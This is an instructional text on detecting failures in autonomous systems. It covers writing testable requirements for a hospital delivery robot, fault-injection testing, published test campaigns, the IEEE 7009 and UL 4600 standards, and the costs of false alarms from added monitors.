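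Three days without an entry would have proved little about the update of 6 November. Eight entries in 37 days is one every 4.6 days. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about two weeks without an entry to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and more than four months to show that it had fallen to a tenth. Even these estimates are optimistic, because the rule assumes independent events and Waymo's came in groups of five, seven and three when several cars met the same road closure. It is therefore better to count the three cars of 9 November as one occurrence. At the old rate, the chance of at least one occurrence within three days was about even, so the entries of 9 November show that the update had not solved the problem, but not that it had made things worse.

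Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, it must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The ban prevents Waymo from collecting that evidence with empty cars, but it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist on board (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Those miles will accumulate more slowly, but the specialist can notice a closed lane when the software does not.

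## Writing and testing an observability requirement

No test can show that a robot meets the requirement "the robot shall detect failures", because the requirement doesn't specify any failure, time limit or observer. A robot that reports only a flat battery could arguably comply.

*The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Carnegie Mellon University fed corrupted messages to robot software. Most of the systems had no testable safety specification. One ground vehicle did, and the testers found 22 of its 27 bugs only because they checked for broken safety rules as well as crashes.

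### The parts of a requirement

A testable requirement for the delivery robot's camera might read:

> If the camera's picture stops changing while frames keep arriving, the robot's computer must detect this within 0.5 seconds by comparing successive frames. It must then stop the robot and blank the operator's picture. It may miss at most one freeze in 100 and give at most one false alarm per month of driving. It must store the frame checksums and the time of the alarm. Engineers will test this by repeating the last frame, with new frame numbers, while the robot drives.

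This requirement gives the failure condition, the signal that reveals it, the observer, the time limit, the permitted errors, the response, the record and the test. The half-second limit comes from the earlier example of a trolley one metre ahead, which leaves about 0.56 seconds for detection.

The University of York's *Defining understanding requirements*, which bases its guidance on underwater robots, recommends asking which quantities a robot must measure, how far each may deviate, and whether the data's resolution is fine enough. For example, a camera that sends 30 frames a second meets a half-second limit, but one that sends a single frame each second does not.

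The failure condition needs the most careful wording. Zizyte and colleagues found that ArduPilot, a drone autopilot, kept its speed in each direction below the limit while its overall speed exceeded it. With a limit of 1 m/s in each of two perpendicular directions, a machine can travel diagonally at 1.4 m/s. In several systems, a commanded speed that was negative or not a number also led to a violation.

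Monitors can look for unusual behaviour without written conditions, but they miss many problems. Katz, Hutchison and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness*, monitored low-level activity such as memory use in the software of a simulated warehouse robot. Their best monitor caught half of the violations of hand-written safety rules, whereas checking only for crashes caught 6%. A quarter of the monitor's alarms matched no violation, but Katz and colleagues warn that people are bad at writing complete rules, so some of those alarms may have been real problems.

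### Four failures of the delivery robot

The table applies the same form to four failures. The limits are invented, and a hospital would have to work out its own.

| | Dead stop relay | Frozen camera image | Person trapped against the wheels | Lost radio link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure condition | Motors still have voltage 0.1 s after the coil switches off | Picture stops changing while frames arrive | A wheel presses on or drags a person or their clothing | No valid message from the operator's station for 0.5 s |
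| Signal | Motor voltage, read with the relay closed and then open | Ten identical frames in a row | **None that is reliable: cannot be met with present sensors** | Gap in the numbered messages |
| Observer | Robot's computer, in the dock | Robot's computer | Robot's computer | Robot's computer and, separately, the operator's station |
| Time limit | Before the robot leaves the dock | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 0.5 s to stop, 60 s to send someone |
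| Permitted misses | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Permitted false alarms per robot | One a year | One a month | One a week | One a week |
| Response | Stay docked, call a technician | Stop, blank the operator's picture | Stop, release the brakes, call staff | Clear any doorway, stop, resume when the link returns |
| Record | Both voltages and the time | Frame checksums and the time | All sensor data until the person is free | Message numbers and times |
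| Test | Bridge the relay's contacts with a wire | Repeat the last frame with new numbers | Push a padded dummy leg against the wheels | Block the radio messages |

Including a time limit in the relay's failure condition reveals a weakness in the robot's existing docking check. The check waits a full second before taking its reading, so it misses contacts that open late but within that second. A reading after 0.1 seconds would catch them.

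*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to help turn ISO 13849-1 into rules for a robot's safety controller. One rule requires the system to detect a dangerous failure no later than the next time someone needs the safety function. The docking check will usually meet this rule, but not if the relay welds and someone presses the button during the same trip.

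The camera's time limit matters even more if a learned policy uses the images. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tested two vision-language-action models with faulty cameras. When the camera that viewed the whole scene went black, the models succeeded in 28.9% and 51.6% of attempts, but when it froze, they succeeded in less than 10%. A learned failure monitor may not detect an outdated image. When Li and colleagues gave one an image five steps old, its alarm decision changed in only 2.6% of cases, compared with 28.2% for a black image. The robot therefore needs a separate check that compares frames.

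The radio link has two time limits because a short loss and a long one need different responses. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for drones. The mission software could react to a lost signal after 20 seconds and the autopilot only after 60, leaving the mission time to recover.

### The requirement the robot cannot meet

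The robot has no reliable signal for a trapped person. If a foot lifts the drive wheels, the sensor readings are the same as on a wet floor. If the robot drags someone's gown, the encoders and lidar may agree, and the motor current may rise no more than it would under a heavy load.

The designers could add a sensor, such as a pressure-sensitive strip around the bottom of the cabinet and the wheel openings. The strip would also react to blankets and door sills, and it would need its own test in the dock. A guard that keeps feet away from the wheels may be better, since it reduces the hazard itself.

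The hospital could instead restrict where and how fast the robot drives. At 0.3 m/s, with the same delays and braking, it would stop in 0.17 metres instead of 0.77. But each trip would take three times as long, which could use up much of a specimen's 25-minute deadline. A slow robot can also still trap a foot. Keeping it in service corridors would protect patients but not staff.

The last option is to accept the risk openly. A named manager would sign a statement that the robot cannot detect a trapped person, with an estimate of how often someone might be trapped and a date for review. This is more honest than writing "operator monitors" in the table, since a remote operator could not react within 0.2 seconds. Accepting the risk is still hard to justify here, because patients would bear it when a fairly simple strip could reduce it. The hospital should fit the strip and keep the robot in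 service corridors until the strip works.

### Testing by fault injection

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause or imitate a fault and measure how the system responds. They can also use it to check figures that would otherwise be estimated. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied it as a way to measure the coverage of digital control systems in power plants.

To test the frozen-camera requirement, an engineer first chooses where to insert the fault. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes redirecting sensor messages in ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework, through an extra program that can corrupt, delay or withhold them. To simulate a freeze, the program would keep sending the last image with new frame numbers and times. This method doesn't test the camera or its cable. A device that imitates the camera, like the one at GM, tests more of the path that images travel.

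The type of injected fault has to match the purpose of the test. PX4's *System Failure Injection*, a manual for an open-source drone autopilot, describes two settings for failing a motor, "off" and "wrong". Both stop the motor, but "off" also reports the failure to the control software, so only "wrong" tests whether the software can detect it.

The engineer then runs the robot without any fault to count false alarms, which can take longer than the rest of the test. Showing with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once a month on average takes about three months of driving without one, or about nine days with ten robots.

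Testers next inject the freezes at different speeds and in different corridors. By the rule of three, 300 freezes without a miss would support a limit of one miss in 100. If all 300 happened in the same corridor at the same speed, they would provide little more evidence than a single trial.

The engineer must confirm in every run that the injected fault took effect. PX4 accepts commands for some faults that the chosen simulator does not apply, so a drone may seem to tolerate a fault that never occurred.

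The engineer measures the time from the start of the fault to the alarm and to a complete stop, and checks that the message names the right fault and that the log is complete. Finally, the engineer removes the fault and checks that the robot does not start moving unexpectedly.

*FaultGene* (2026), which uses a language model to write fault tests for self-driving software, estimates that preparing each type of fault by hand takes 12 hours. Its automatic method takes 10 minutes per type and reduces a test campaign from 440 hours to 203.

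### Results from two test campaigns

*RoboFACTS* (Lorite-Mora, 2026) presents software that checks whether a robot experiment ran as planned. In 60 simulated drone runs, Lorite-Mora injected faults that had previously occurred in the laboratory. The checks rejected 40 of these runs (67%) and counted the other 20 as valid. They rejected none of the 20 runs without a fault.

The missed faults left the drone flying in the wrong simulated world or the simulator running the wrong one. The software had a check for one of these faults, but it only counted running programs and found the expected number. Accepting the bad runs raised the average position error of hovering drones by 28%. Lorite-Mora then added two checks, which blocked all 15 runs of the three missed faults before take-off. But Lorite-Mora wrote these checks with those faults in mind, so the result does not predict how well the software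 would detect unfamiliar ones.

In simulated teams of 5 to 20 robots, the checks detected all 120 injected faults and identified exactly the faulty robot in 115 cases. They also detected all eight faults injected on real drones. More persuasively, they detected four unplanned problems on the same day, including a motor that did not start.

Khan, Ivaki and Madeira (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Drones Resilience*, injected 840 faults into the motion sensors of simulated drones running PX4. With two-second faults, 80% of flights failed. The autopilot's emergency response activated in only 27% of those failures, and the rest crashed. With 30-second faults, 90% of flights failed, but the emergency response activated in 66% of the failures.

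The two-second faults therefore caused more crashes than the 30-second ones, in 58% of all flights compared with 30%. This may be partly because the emergency response takes at least 1.9 seconds. That can't be the whole explanation, because five- and ten-second faults led to crashes in about 62% of flights. The study assumed that each fault affected all the backup sensors at once. Its results are a good reason to test several fault durations, but do not give a crash rate for real drones.

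### Why injected faults can mislead

The measured detection rate depends heavily on who or what chose the faults. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) injected software defects into the same 37 functions of a cloud-computing system, using one tool that followed fixed rules and two language models that wrote defects based on real bugs.

| Source of the defects | Runs with an observable failure | Service crashes | Share that a crash detector would catch |
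|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 22 | 5 | 23% |

The same crash detector would look six times better when tested on defects generated by DeepSeek than on defects generated by fixed rules. In one of the two services tested, the fixed rules also produced more silent failures, in which an operation reported success but left something unusable. De Rosa and colleagues studied cloud software, so the percentages will not transfer to robots, but a detector's test results probably depend on how the defects are generated there too.

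Injected faults are also usually simpler than real ones. A test program freezes the camera completely at a known moment, while a loose connector might freeze it for a fifth of a second whenever the robot crosses a door sill. Real faults can occur together, as when a weak battery disturbs the camera and the radio at once. Some failures involve no broken part to imitate. If a detector misses people lying on the floor, for example, engineers need a dummy to reproduce the failure. Hospitals should therefore add the faults that occur in service to the test collection, including those that no monitor detected.

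### IEEE 7009 and UL 4600

IEEE 7009-2024 is a standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous systems. IEEE (2024) describes it as a baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms. The chair of its working group calls it a "requirement-based framework" in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wallace). The standard is free to read.

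According to an early summary on StandICT.eu, a European standards website, the standard would provide ways to test how safely a system fails and to grade the result "on a scale from weak to strong". IEEE's summary of the published standard does not mention this scale. The variety of machines makes a common scale difficult. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021) discusses failures from wear, harsh surroundings and inadequate models of the environment, with examples from a heavily regulated sector and a lightly regulated one. No single time limit would suit both, so developers must derive their own from the hazard. The working group is also preparing an extension, IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, on how to intervene when a system behaves anomalously.

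UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, has more specific requirements for detection. Developers must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. According to Zizyte and colleagues, the standard requires both fault injection and monitoring during operation. Claims about perception need at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which used a draft of the standard. Developers must also keep checking the safety case with data from vehicles in service, using measures called safety performance indicators, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). For the delivery robot, one indicator could be the number of missed doors per 1,000 trips.

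UL 4600 leaves the limits to the developer. Underwriters Laboratories, which publishes the standard, says it sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case also defines what "safe" means. This flexibility is reasonable for new technology, but a hospital that buys a robot with a UL 4600 safety case still needs to read the limits in that safety case.

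UL 4600 also fits a hospital robot imperfectly. The first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), has detailed checklists for light road vehicles but makes no specific attempt to cover other machines. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the standard does not cover how well people supervise a system. If the hospital's table names the remote operator as an observer, the evidence for that entry has to come from another source.

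### Does more monitoring always make a robot safer?

The argument that a new monitor reduces harm overall rests on four premises: the monitor detects failures that existing checks miss, the robot's response is safer than carrying on, the monitor does not cause comparable harm itself, and the money and staff time it uses could not prevent more harm elsewhere.

The first premise fails when a new monitor duplicates an old one. In half of Lorite-Mora's simulated runs, the checks before take-off could block a run, and in the other half they only recorded their results. The same number of bad runs went undetected in both halves, because later checks stopped every fault that the early ones had caught. The early checks saved time, but only a check for something new reduced the number of undetected errors.

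Detecting a failure can be useful and still lead to a harmful response. In a 2020 accident that Chambers and colleagues describe, a drone's unreliable GPS and compass signals triggered an automatic switch to a simpler flight mode. The operator did not notice the switch at first, did not understand the situation it created, lost control and crashed.

Every added response also creates more combinations to test. Chambers and colleagues simulated an operator taking manual control of a drone during take-off. The switch led to a failure in all 20 runs when it came within the first second, in 65% of runs between one and five seconds, and in none after that. Testing the switch only after the first five seconds would not have revealed the problem.

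Needless stops can also be dangerous, for example in a fire doorway. Suppose that a trapped foot would injure someone once in 100,000 missions, and that the new strip prevents nine in ten of these injuries. At the permitted rate of one false alarm a week, a robot that runs 48 missions a day makes about 300 needless stops in 100,000 missions. The strip does more good than harm if fewer than about one in 330 of those stops causes an equally serious injury. The injury rate seems likely to be that low on a level corridor floor, but it might be higher for a walking robot that falls over when it loses power.

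Needless stops add up even if each monitor is worthwhile by itself. If 100 robots each had 20 such monitors, they would make 2,000 needless stops a week. Clearing them at 12 minutes each would take 400 hours, the work of ten full-time employees. The hospital might prevent more injuries by using those people to keep corridors clear. Staff would also learn to ignore the alarms.

Supporters of more monitoring can reply that a monitor can run in the background and only record when it would have stopped the robot, which takes few resources and causes no needless stops. This is a good way to introduce a monitor, as long as something else protects people in the meantime. The hospital could run the new strip this way for a month while the robot stays in service corridors, then connect the strip to the brakes once its false alarms are within the limit.
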